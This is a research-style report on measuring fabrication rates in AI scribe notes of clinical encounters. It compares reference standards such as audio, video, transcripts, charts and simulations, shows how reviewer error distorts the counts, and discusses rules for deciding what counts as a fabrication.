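# Measuring fabrication rates in AI-written summaries of clinical encounters when the truth is uncertain

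## What a fabrication rate is, and why the truth of an encounter is uncertain

An AI scribe is software that listens to an encounter (one meeting between a patient and a clinician, in person or remote) and drafts the clinical note for the patient's record. Some of the content in these drafts has no basis in the encounter. The fabrication rate is the share of a scribe's output that is baseless in this way. Measuring it requires comparing notes with what happened in the encounter, but nobody has a complete record of that.

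Suppose a man phones his doctor about an ankle he twisted the day before. He says that it is puffy and that it hurts when he presses the outer side. The doctor asks a few questions, tells him to rest it, and asks him to come in if he cannot put weight on it by Friday. Under the heading "Examination", the draft note says "Ankle swollen, tender over the outer bone". Almost everything in that line comes from the patient's account, but it implies that a clinician saw the swelling and felt for the tenderness, and the doctor did not examine him. Someone reading the note the next week would take the line as a doctor's finding and might use it to decide about an X-ray. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in telephone-visit notes from two of the three commercial scribes it audited.

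### From sound to signed note

A scribe picks up the sound of an encounter through the microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop. Speech recognition software then converts the audio into a transcript. Several sequences of words can fit the same sounds, so the software chooses a likely one using the audio and patterns from earlier data. It may also label who was speaking. A large language model, which generates text by predicting likely continuations, then uses the transcript and instructions about format to write the draft. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs.

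*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains that each stage has only the previous stage's output to work from. A word that the microphone missed is therefore missing from every later stage. The format instructions are one plausible source of the ankle line. If the template has an examination heading, the model has a section to fill and, after a telephone call, only the patient's description to fill it with. *For the record*, a review of the technology by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), says that some products may also give the model material from the patient's existing record. A draft from such a product can contain a true statement that nobody made during the encounter.

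### Four layers between the event and the note

An AI-written summary of a clinical encounter involves four layers: what happened, what a listener could hear, what the software transcribed, and what it wrote in the note. A statement can be true of one layer but have no support in the next.

The man with the ankle problem limps across his kitchen while he talks on the telephone. "The patient is limping" is true of the event, but the limp can't be heard over the line. Audio from a consulting room also misses what a clinician notices but doesn't say aloud, and what a patient answers by pointing.

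Suppose a doctor on a call asks a patient whether he takes a blood thinner, and he answers "mm-hm". Anyone replaying the call would hear a yes. But O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often mistranscribes or omits such short replies, and if that happens here, the transcript contains a question with no answer. They also describe errors with plainer speech. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one system transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes.

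Leaving out the doctor's advice about Friday is an omission, because the advice is in the transcript and belonged in the note. The examination line is a different problem, a claim in the note that the transcript does not support. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a cardiology clinic's account of its own scribe, gives a real example of an unsupported claim. After a patient described a history of cancer, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

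Whether a sentence counts as a fabrication can therefore depend on the layer a reviewer checks it against. If the orthodontic note repeats the ten minutes, a reviewer with the transcript will pass a sentence that a reviewer with the audio would flag. If the scribe had access to the ankle patient's record and wrote that he takes a blood thinner, the sentence would be true, but a reviewer with only the transcript would find no support for it.

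Transcription alone can change the fabrication rate substantially. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026) compared notes generated from different transcripts and scored them with an automated measure. The mean hallucination rate was 2.35% with human transcripts, 8.98% with off-the-shelf speech recognition software, and 2.51% with software that the researchers had tuned to the task.

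An interpreter can also introduce errors between what the patient says and what the scribe can use. In the simulated encounters of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), two products carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note, including 8 and 10, respectively, of the 10 errors in which the interpreter misrendered the patient. A reviewer who checks those notes against the interpreter's words will miss these errors, because the notes accurately reflect what the interpreter said.

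Better recording reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Even a video of an examination does not show what the clinician's fingers felt. Evaluators often have less than a video, because products differ in whether they keep the audio and transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Anyone measuring a fabrication rate has to choose a reference standard, the record or judgement they will treat as the truth when they check a note, and accept that it is a substitute for what happened.

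### Counting with a reviewer who makes mistakes

In this report, a fabrication is content in a note that the encounter does not support. Many studies call this a hallucination. To count fabrications, a reviewer compares the note with the reference standard item by item and flags each item they judge to be fabricated. For now, an item is a sentence, though it could also be a single claim or the whole note.

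Reviewers miss some fabrications and flag some sound items. Sensitivity is the share of real fabrications that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that the reviewer leaves unflagged. The true rate is the share of items that are fabricated under a stated definition. The apparent rate is the share that the reviewer flags, before any correction for the reviewer's errors.

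Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 sentences, 15 of them fabricated, and goes to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. On average the result looks like this:

| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 12 | 19.7 | 31.7 |
| **Not flagged** | 3 | 965.3 | 968.3 |
| **Total** | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 12 of the 15 fabrications (0.80 × 15) and wrongly flags about 20 of the 985 sound sentences (0.02 × 985). That makes about 32 flags, so the apparent rate is 3.2%, more than twice the true rate of 1.5%.

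The reviewer wrongly flags only 2% of sound sentences, but sound sentences outnumber fabricated ones by about 66 to 1, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. If the notes contained no fabrications, the same reviewer would still flag 20 sentences in 1,000 and report a fabrication rate of 2%.

The reviewer's errors also distort comparisons between products. If a second scribe fabricates half as often, with a true rate of 0.75%, the apparent rate from this reviewer falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%. An analyst who knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true rate from the apparent one. But measuring those two numbers usually means testing the reviewer on sentences already known to be fabricated or not, which requires the trustworthy record that is missing.

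### A forty-fold spread

Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries written by language models.

The checklist covers medical summaries of every kind, including summaries of radiology reports, so its range of 1.47% to 61.6% is not limited to AI scribes. It cites *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) for the range, but the main text of that review of 30 studies does not contain it. The 1.47% figure matches a result from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which is a share of note sentences. The checklist names no individual study for the 61.6% figure, so a reader cannot tell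 what it is a percentage of.

Some of the spread must come from the software, since products and tasks differ, but the percentages also often count different things. The 47% in the trial report *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) is the share of surveyed staff who said they had come across hallucinations, and does not directly measure the share of notes that contain them. The nursing study's 2.35% is the share of generated text that was hallucinated, while 8.56% of its samples contained at least one hallucination. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, point out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include clinical inconsistencies and even omissions. The reviewer in the table reports a rate of 2% even for flawless notes, which is already above the lowest published figure. Anyone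 using these figures has to work out how much of the forty-fold difference comes from the scribes and how much from the way people measured them.

### What the signer and the buyer need to know

The fabrication rate affects how closely a clinician should read a draft. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of them directly about the technology. The direct guidance treats a draft as provisional until a clinician has checked it, and under professional rules that clinician remains responsible for the final record. Some of the guidance requires clinicians to check the draft without specifying a method or how long the check should take.

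If a clinician signs 20 notes a day and each has 40 sentences, a true fabrication rate of 1.5% would put an average of 12 fabricated sentences in the day's drafts. A rate of 0.1% would put fewer than one. At the higher rate, the clinician has reason to check every line. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would come to an hour and a half for 20 notes. In the study that produced the 1.47% figure, 44% of the hallucinated sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or management if nobody had corrected them.

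Hospitals and health systems need the rate earlier, when they choose a product. The Auditor General of Ontario's audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), covers the province's selection of 20 approved scribe vendors. Officials had tested the products on two simulated conversations. The Ars Technica article *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that nine vendors' products hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that note accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research body, adds that the selection relied heavily on the vendors'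 own claims.

Nine vendors out of 20 is 45%, which is a share of vendors, though it too is easy to misread as a fabrication rate. Two conversations are also too few to show that the other 11 vendors' scribes don't fabricate. If notes are independent, a scribe that fabricates something in one note out of three has a 44% chance of producing two notes with no fabrications.

Vendors' own figures can be just as hard to use. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2024 that Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company selling AI documentation tools to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general said the company's metrics were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. Checking such a claim by human review would be very hard, whatever the unit. The reviewer in the table would wrongly flag about 2,000 of every 100,000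 sound items, and someone would have to check every flag to find out whether the one real fabrication was among them.

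## Choosing the record to check the note against

The reference standard for a note might be a video, an audio recording, a transcript, a form filled in by an observer, the clinician's memory, the patient's account or the patient's existing chart. For a simulated encounter, it might also be the script. The choice can change the count of fabrications even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

Suppose the man with the twisted ankle comes in on Friday, and the clinic is trying out a scribe with a camera as well as a microphone. The doctor presses along the outer side of the ankle without speaking, and the man winces. He holds up the box of tablets he has been taking, and the doctor reads the label and nods. Then the doctor tells him to keep the foot raised. The draft says that the ankle is tender, that he takes naproxen 250 mg, that he has never broken a bone, and that the doctor advised keeping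 the foot raised. Nobody mentioned broken bones during the visit, though his chart doesn't list any.

A reviewer with a good video would flag only one of the four statements, the invented one about broken bones. A reviewer with only the audio would flag three, because the tenderness and the tablets could not be heard. A reviewer with only the old chart would also flag three, but would probably pass the invented one.

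### The chart that a clinician wrote

The chart is the easiest record to use because it already exists. It might be a note the clinician wrote about the same encounter, or the entries from earlier visits. Researchers who compared charts with more direct evidence of the encounter found a lot of charted content with no visible or audible basis, even though a clinician's signature makes a chart look authoritative.

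Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine emergency medicine residents, who are licensed doctors still training in their specialty, through 180 encounters at two teaching hospitals. Audio recorders in the room captured the residents' questions, and observers noted each step of the physical examination on a form. The researchers compared the recordings and forms with the signed notes. The review of systems is the part of a note that lists symptoms by body system, and the recordings supported 38.5% of the groups documented there (755 of 1,961). Observers corroborated 53.2% of the documented examination systems that contained something observable (760 of 1,429).

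Ready-made text partly explains the first figure. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor had entered a statement that all other systems were negative, and the researchers counted that as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored those statements, the recordings supported 54.2% of the documented systems.

Concealed recordings revealed similar problems in notes from outpatient visits. Weiner et al. (2024) summarise a 2020 study by a separate team, whose lead author is also called Weiner. Trained actors visited 36 physicians unannounced, playing one of four cases, and secretly recorded the conversation. Across 105 encounters, the physicians' notes contained 181 findings that did not occur (about 1.7 per encounter) and left out 455 that did (about 4.3 per encounter).

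Some parts of a chart are much less reliable than others. *The ethical problem of false positives* (Dresselhaus et al., 2002) also used unannounced actors, comparing their reports of 160 visits to 20 physicians with the medical records. Of all the items measured, 6.4% were false positives, meaning the physician had recorded something the actor did not report. The false positive rate was 33.0% for physical examination, 30.4% for diagnosis, 16.6% for history and 8.2% for treatment.

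All four of those rates are above 6.4%, so they must have a different denominator. A false positive rate is usually calculated only over the items that the actor said the physician did not do, which would explain the gap. On that reading, the records listed as done about a third of the examination steps that the actors said had not happened. Individual physicians' rates ranged from 9.8% to 39.7%.

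Checking an AI scribe's note against a chart like this can miss fabrications. In Berdahl and colleagues' study of patients who came in with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers had seen nothing to support 27 of the 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations. If a scribe invented a normal throat examination for one of these patients, its note might well match the doctor's own.

Gaps in the chart have the opposite effect, which may be larger. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of charts with audio recordings. The charts contained 83% of the blood pressure measurements taken, but only 31% of the advice to stop smoking and 29% of the counselling about alcohol. If a doctor gave advice to stop smoking in 100 encounters and an AI scribe recorded it correctly every time, a reviewer using charts like these would find support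 for 31 of the statements and wrongly flag the other 69.

A signed AI draft is an even weaker reference than a note the clinician wrote from scratch, because it still contains any fabrication the clinician overlooked. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes editing data for 960 drafts at the University of California, Davis, of which physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. Comparing those 143 drafts with their final versions would give a fabrication rate of zero, whatever the drafts contained. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so a rate inferred from edits would depend heavily on who was editing.

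Physician-written notes are more useful as a comparison arm, which is how Palm and colleagues used them. A hospital may reasonably want to know whether an AI scribe makes more errors than its doctors do, but to find out, it has to check both sets of notes against a separate record.

### What the observers could have missed

The researchers who found these errors in charts also had imperfect references. Ten of the 12 observers in the emergency department study were undergraduates, and Berdahl and colleagues acknowledge that the observers may have missed manoeuvres that only a physician would notice. They may also have missed times when the doctor went back to the patient alone. The observers followed the residents, but a supervising physician could edit the final note using their own findings. If the supervisor listened to the patient's lungs after the observer had left, the entry would be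 true but would count as unsupported.

When two student observers watched the same examination, they agreed on 96.8% of items. This shows they filled in the form consistently, but they would also agree if both failed to recognise a manoeuvre.

Observers missing manoeuvres probably doesn't explain most of the result, though. For the patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genitourinary examinations lacked support, compared with the 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations. Looking into someone's ears is about as easy to see as pressing on their abdomen, so inattentive observers should have missed many examinations of both kinds.

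The study also lost data in a way that could have made the charts look more accurate. The researchers had told the doctors that the study was about how doctors take histories and examine patients, because doctors who expected a check on their notes might have behaved differently. When the researchers revealed the real purpose, three of the 12 doctors withdrew, which removed a quarter of the 240 observed encounters. Berdahl and Schriger (2020), in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation*, attribute the withdrawals to fears about legal consequences and reputation, and doctors with less accurate notes may have had more reason for such fears.

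The concealed recordings in the 2020 study have a different weakness. They don't capture examinations that the physician carried out in silence. Where the researchers had only audio, a true finding could look false because nobody had said it aloud.

Live observation also limits what an evaluator of an AI scribe can check later, because the observer's form covers only the items printed on it and whatever the observer thought to add. If a draft mentions a past reaction to penicillin and nobody wrote anything down about allergies, the evaluator can't replay the encounter to find out whether it came up.

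### Video, and sound without pictures

Video shows much of what an observer would see, and a reviewer can replay it. Berdahl and Schriger considered it for their study but worried that patients with embarrassing conditions would refuse, and that capturing a complete examination would require two or more camera angles. They ruled out audio alone because they wanted to know what the doctors did with their hands.

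Researchers who film encounters sometimes check the notes only against a transcript of the audio. Weiner et al. filmed 49 primary care encounters at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, but their reviewers compared the notes with transcripts. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the transcripts did not contain. The researchers say they would have expected a transcript to include this information, and they suspect that templates inserted standard text. Even so, some of these lines could describe something the clinician saw. In *Lost in transcription*, a study of 135 surgical ward rounds, the researchers also filmed the encounters and compared transcripts of the discussion with the case notes. Reviewers who have video can check it when a transcript isn't enough to verify a line in the note.

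Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, measured how much accuracy an AI scribe loses without video. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated medication histories, interviews that establish which medicines a patient takes and how. A scribe built on Google's Gemini model extracted 2,160 items from the videos and then processed the audio alone. It got 98% of the items right with video and 81% with audio alone.

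Almost all of the loss was in details that people showed without saying. Accuracy for the strength and form of a medicine, which appear on the box, fell from 97% to 28%, while accuracy for the reason the patient took it stayed at 99%. Without the pictures, this scribe mostly left details out rather than entering wrong ones. Omissions rose from 10 to 358, while wrong entries rose from 36 to 52, an increase that could be due to chance.

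A human reviewer who has only the audio lacks the same information as an audio-only scribe. The scribe got 362 of the 372 entries for strength and form right with video, and 105 with audio alone. If the reviewer could make out no more from the audio than the scribe did, about 257 of the correct entries made with video would look unsupported.

Medication histories are an extreme case, because these interviews always involved packages that someone could hold up to the camera. A study of more varied primary care visits gives a better idea of what audio usually misses. In *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, Luck and Peabody (2002) had actors complete a checklist of what the doctor did, then checked the answers against covert audio recordings. They could compare 1,258 items. Audio could not settle another 287 (19% of the total), all from the physical examination, because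 they were purely visual.

Video does not guarantee a correct reference either. In the medication study, a second pharmacist questioned 45 entries in the human-written reference, and a third reviewer changed 11 of them. Eleven mistakes in 2,160 entries is a low error rate, but the scribe made only 46 errors with video, so leaving the reference uncorrected could have shifted the scribe's error count by almost a quarter.

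Despite its gaps, audio is a good reference for checking whether a scribe that received only sound had any basis for what it wrote, because the reviewer has the same sound. Software buyers often want to know this, but a clinician about to sign the note has to know whether it is true. The recording may not help with that for the examination findings.

### Transcripts and the errors inside them

Reading is faster than listening, so reviewers often work from a transcript. The scribe's own transcript is the most convenient, but using it creates a serious problem because speech recognition software that generates likely text can get words wrong and also produce phrases that nobody said, particularly during silence or background noise.

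If the doctor feels the ankle in silence for half a minute and the transcription software fills the gap with "I've had some chest pain as well", the language model may write "Reports chest pain" in the note. A reviewer who checks the note against the transcript will find the invented line attributed to the patient and pass the sentence.

The choice of record can have a large effect on the measured fabrication rate. In a hypothetical set of notes with 1,000 sentences, 20 have no basis in what anyone said. Eight of the 20 come from errors in the scribe's transcript, and the language model added the other 12. A reviewer who makes no mistakes would report a fabrication rate of 2.0% using the audio but 1.2% using the transcript. Better training for reviewers would not close this gap, because the eight sentences match the transcript.

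The same problem can distort product comparisons. A scribe with poor speech recognition and a cautious language model could look better than one with good speech recognition and a less cautious model, even if the first scribe's notes contained more false statements. In the nursing study described earlier, notes made from off-the-shelf speech recognition had almost four times the mean hallucination rate of notes made from human transcripts, so speech recognition is too important to leave out of the check.

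A second speech recognition program is only a partial solution. It may not repeat the invented chest pain, but it may miss an "mm-hm" that the first program caught, and the reviewer will then flag an accurate sentence. A person can make a more trustworthy transcript by listening to the audio. In Luck and Peabody's study, one transcriptionist typed up every recording, and a trained abstractor checked each transcript against the recording. Evaluators can also rate the transcript separately from the note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of products for primary care, rated both. If the transcript is good and the note is bad, the fault probably lies with the language model.

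All of these checks require the audio, which some products delete automatically, so an evaluator has to arrange the reference before the first encounter. The vendor may keep the audio, the transcript and the unedited draft for different lengths of time, so it helps to ask about each. A reviewer needs the audio to detect words that the speech recognition software invented, and the unedited draft to distinguish what the scribe wrote from what the clinician changed.

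A hospital can make its own recordings, but it needs consent, and the people who take part may not be typical. Weiner et al. recorded an encounter only if both patient and clinician agreed, and they enrolled only patients who spoke English. The ward round study also required a good understanding of English. Speech recognition software probably transcribes the patients in these studies more accurately than many of the people excluded, so a fabrication rate measured on similar recordings may be lower than the rate for the whole clinic.

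### Asking the people who were there

If there is no recording, the clinician is the obvious person to ask. Taylor and colleagues did this with 31 physicians who used an AI scribe during a two-month pilot in 2024. The physicians checked 356 of their own drafts, out of 7,545 that the scribe produced, and answered a short survey about each, including whether the draft contained inaccurate information that nobody had discussed and the AI had made up. They said yes for 41 notes, or 11.5%.

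Clinicians know things that no recording contains, such as what a lump felt like, and they may also know the patient's history. The errors these physicians reported included a false statement that a patient was on methadone and an unsupported history of osteoporosis. An outside reviewer with a transcript could find that nobody had mentioned osteoporosis, but could not tell whether the patient had it.

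The weakness of this check is that it relies on the clinician's memory. Half of the reviews took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. By then a doctor may have seen a dozen other patients. The doctor will still notice a bizarre fabrication but may miss a plausible one. If a draft says "advised to return if symptoms worsen", and the doctor gives that advice to nearly everyone, the doctor has little reason to suspect that this patient didn't hear it. Clinicians can also forget something they did say and flag it by mistake, but that is probably rarer, since they seldom question a line that sounds familiar.

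The physicians had also volunteered as early adopters, and most checked fewer than the 20 notes the researchers requested. Nobody knows whether the notes they skipped were better or worse than the ones they checked.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) also relies on clinicians who audited their own notes, on the grounds that independent validation is difficult because the workings of the models are proprietary. But a reviewer needs a recording of the encounter, not knowledge of how the model works, to check whether a patient mentioned chest pain.

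Patients are the best authority on some questions, such as whether they have stopped taking a medicine, but they are less reliable on what the doctor did. Luck and Peabody's study gives a rough upper limit on that reliability, because its actors had five training sessions and filled in the checklist straight after the visit. Measured against the transcript, the actors reported 95% of the things the doctor did, but also 15% of the things the doctor did not do. The researchers had told them to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt, which probably explains some of these extra items. Others may be missing from the transcript because doctor and patient were talking at once.

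Accuracy at that level would still be a problem for measuring rare fabrications. If AI drafts recorded 1,000 actions, 15 of which never happened, the actors would fail to confirm about 13 of the 15 and about 49 of the 985 real ones. That makes 62 unconfirmed actions, an apparent fabrication rate of 6.2% when the true rate is 1.5%. The actors in the study by Dresselhaus and colleagues also had to rely on memory, so some of the false positives there may be things the physician did and the actor forgot.

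### Visits with a known script

In a simulated visit, the evaluators decide in advance what the patient will say. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes how one team prepared 14 such visits. Experts wrote a storyboard for each case and used it to train a professional actor. After a dry run, the team staged the visit in a mock examination room and recorded it. Professional transcribers typed up the audio, and two clinical experts used the transcript and the storyboard to list the key elements a note should report.

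The transcript is necessary because people depart from a storyboard. If the actor improvises a sore throat, the scribe's record of it is not a fabrication. The list of key elements works well for finding omissions, because a reviewer can look for each element in the note. A fabrication could be about anything, so the reviewer also has to check each statement in the note against the transcript.

Staging also lets researchers plant errors. In the interpreter study described earlier, the researchers wrote 20 interpreter errors into five scripts. They knew what the patient had really said, so they could see which errors reached the notes. With a real encounter, they would have needed a reviewer who understood both languages.

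Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 products tested fabricated information, adding steps to the treatment plan such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. These results are clear because the conversations were simulated, so the doctor could not have ordered the blood tests after the recording stopped.

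A simulation also lets evaluators play the same visit to several products. Anderson and colleagues did this with five commercial scribes and 14 simulated encounters in a 2025 study in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*. Praxis EMR, which sells medical record software, gives the study's error rate as 26.3% in *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post arguing against AI scribes. That figure covers errors in general, so it is not a fabrication rate.

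Simulated speech is often easier for AI scribes to process than real speech. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) started from 11 real encounters, but a senior physician edited the transcripts for clarity before anyone read them aloud to the scribes. That kind of editing tends to remove the interruptions and half-finished sentences that cause trouble in a clinic. Critics of simulated tests doubt that the results apply to real visits. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that after the Ontario audit, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, correctly stressed that the errors had occurred while officials were reviewing the scribes and not in appointments. That doesn't show that the products do better in appointments.

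Evaluators can add the difficulties of real visits to simulated ones. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, some of the actors' visits to 16 specialists included a translator, a family member or a noisy intrusion. NEJM Clinician describes another test with five simulated visits. Two involved accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. This is a sensible way to find out whether masks cause errors. But evaluators who choose how often each difficulty occurs also influence the average error rate, and one masked visit in five may not match the proportion in any real clinic. A simulated patient may also have no past records, in which case the test can't show how a scribe handles old information from a chart.

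Unannounced actors are a compromise, because they see a real doctor during a real working day. However, Berdahl and Schriger decided against using them, partly because the American College of Emergency Physicians opposes fictitious patients, who can delay care for people in critical condition. Doctors also often detect the actors, and reported doing so in 27 of Luck and Peabody's 40 recorded visits.

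Simulations are best for comparing products and testing reviewers, because the evaluators know which statements are false. To learn how often a scribe fabricates in everyday use, evaluators have to study real encounters and accept a less certain reference. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended mandatory live demonstrations for future purchases of AI systems. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, agreed with the recommendation but promised only to consider live demonstrations.

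### Using more than one record

No single record is enough to check every line of a real note, but an evaluator can use different records for different lines. Berdahl and colleagues first set aside the content that their observers had no way to check, such as "respirations unlabored". In 272 of the 1,701 documented examination systems (16%), all the content was of this kind, so they left those systems out of the rate.

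Reviewers can also keep sentences that the audio can't settle and report the fabrication rate as a range. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 sentences against the audio, which supports 965 and shows that 10 are fabrications. The other 25 describe things that would have made no sound. The fabrication rate is then between 1.0% and 3.5%. If the clinician reviews those 25 sentences the same afternoon, confirms 22 and rejects 3, the estimate becomes 1.3%. Anyone who distrusts the clinician's memory can still use the wider range.

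The table assumes that a reviewer flags whatever the record does not support. The last column gives the likely effect on the fabrication rate.

| Record | Main blind spot | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct observation** | Moments when the observer was absent, manoeuvres they did not recognise, and anything they did not write down | Too high |
| **Video** | Anything out of view, and what the clinician felt by touch | Slightly too high |
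| **Audio** | Silent examinations, gestures, and labels that nobody read aloud | Too high for examination findings, small for spoken content |
| **The scribe's own transcript** | Words that the speech recognition software misheard or invented | Too low for spoken content, too high for anything silent |
| **Clinician's memory** | Plausible statements that match the clinician's usual practice | Probably too low |
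| **Patient's account** | Actions that the patient forgot or did not recognise | Too high when fabrications are rare |
| **Existing chart** | Things the clinician did but never recorded, and recorded things that never happened | Usually too high, but too low where the chart contains the same false statement |
| **Simulated visit with a script** | The disorder of real encounters, and information from past records | Small for the simulated visits, probably too low for everyday use |

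## Deciding what counts as a fabrication

Two reviewers with the same perfect recording can report different fabrication rates if they disagree about whether an inference counts as support. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she gets breathless on the stairs and that her ankles swell by evening. The doctor listens to her chest and orders a heart scan, and the draft note says "Likely heart failure". One reviewer flags the line because the doctor never said it. The other accepts it because most doctors would suspect heart failure from those symptoms.

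A review standard defines when a reviewer should flag an item. It must first specify whether a statement has to be wrong to count as a fabrication or need only be missing from the record. It must then specify how to treat inferences, facts from the chart, stock phrases, plans, retracted remarks and trivial details.

### Absent from the record, or false

If a patient says he has never smoked and the note calls him a smoker, the note contradicts the encounter. If nobody mentioned smoking, the same line is unsupported but could be true. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in hospital discharge summaries, distinguishes contradicted statements from unsupported ones. Changing pneumonia to tuberculosis conflicts with the patient's records, but an invented appendectomy may not, and then a checker's only reason to suspect it is that the records contain no evidence for it.

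Reviewers need to count unsupported statements as well as contradicted ones. Counting only contradictions would leave out the invented appendectomy and many of the referrals and blood tests that scribes added in the Ontario audit, and a fabrication rate without those is of little use. Reviewers will have to accept that some of the unsupported statements they count are true, because a gap in the recording can make a true statement look unsupported, though it rarely makes one look contradicted.

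Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, use general-knowledge questions with short reference answers to show what happens when a test treats claims as false because they are missing from the reference. Under the criterion they call reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if the reference does not support at least one of its claims. Factual correctness counts an answer as a hallucination only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and untrue.

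The two criteria give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail. For example, if the reference answer is just "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, an inland city" is true but fails the faithfulness test.

One person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and the researchers then had language models judge the same answers under each criterion. Of 300 answers written by the model Mistral-7B, the person found 147 free of hallucinations. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 under a faithfulness instruction and 40 under a factual-correctness instruction. However, under the factual-correctness instruction it also missed 17 of the 153 answers that the person had found to contain hallucinations, while it missed none under the faithfulness instruction. In a separate test with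 a smaller model, changing how detailed the instruction was made no detectable difference as long as the criterion stayed the same.

Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, and a clinical note is a kind of summary. A faithful note can still be wrong, for example if it repeats a dose the patient misremembered.

Some definitions put unsupported claims and false ones under one label. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not support it or if it is medically incorrect. If a doctor wrongly tells a patient that antibiotics will cure his cold, a note that accurately reports the advice would count as containing a hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes any "misleading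 medical content" that a model generates. A buyer could not use a rate based on either definition to work out how often a scribe invents things.

### Chart facts, stock phrases, plans and retractions

Suppose a draft says "History of high blood pressure", which is in the patient's chart but was not mentioned during the visit. An evaluator might accept the line because it is true and the next reader may need it. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from Britain's medical device regulator, describes drafting software that legitimately adds information from the record. An evaluator might instead count the line as a fabrication because charts contain errors, and a scribe that copies an old error into a new note makes it look as if someone confirmed it that day. A sensible compromise is to accept the line if the scribe had access to the chart, and to record where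 the support came from.

If a scribe has no access to the patient's chart, a detail missing from the recording can't have come from there. Fox and colleagues gave their three scribes no patient records, and when a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Even the correct name would have been a fabrication, because the scribe would have been guessing.

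Stock phrases for normal findings are harder to classify. Doctors write "alert, in no acute distress" about almost anyone who walks in and holds a conversation, so a reviewer who flags it every time will fill the count with lines that no clinician would correct. "Chest clear" is different because it reports the result of an examination that someone should have carried out, not just an observation. One workable rule is to pass a phrase if the conversation supports it and to flag any phrase that implies a specific examination, unless there is evidence of that examination.

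Under almost any rule, reviewers should flag plans that the note records as completed actions. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, the patient still had to arrange an ECG with reception, but the note recorded that the clinic had performed it that day. In another, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. Reviewers should be more forgiving of shorthand, since "ECG" under "Plan" probably means that the ECG has not yet been done.

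Retracted remarks can mislead a reviewer who searches the transcript for matching words. A clinician in the same study proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately changed it to a brace. The note read "Thumb spica applied", and a search for "thumb spica" would appear to confirm it. Reviewers should treat a speaker's correction as replacing the earlier remark.

### When the software draws the conclusion

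*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the treatment of inference can affect the fabrication rate. A language model wrote notes from 100 anonymised transcripts of visits in a range of specialties. An automated judge, also a language model, then checked whether each claim in the notes had support.

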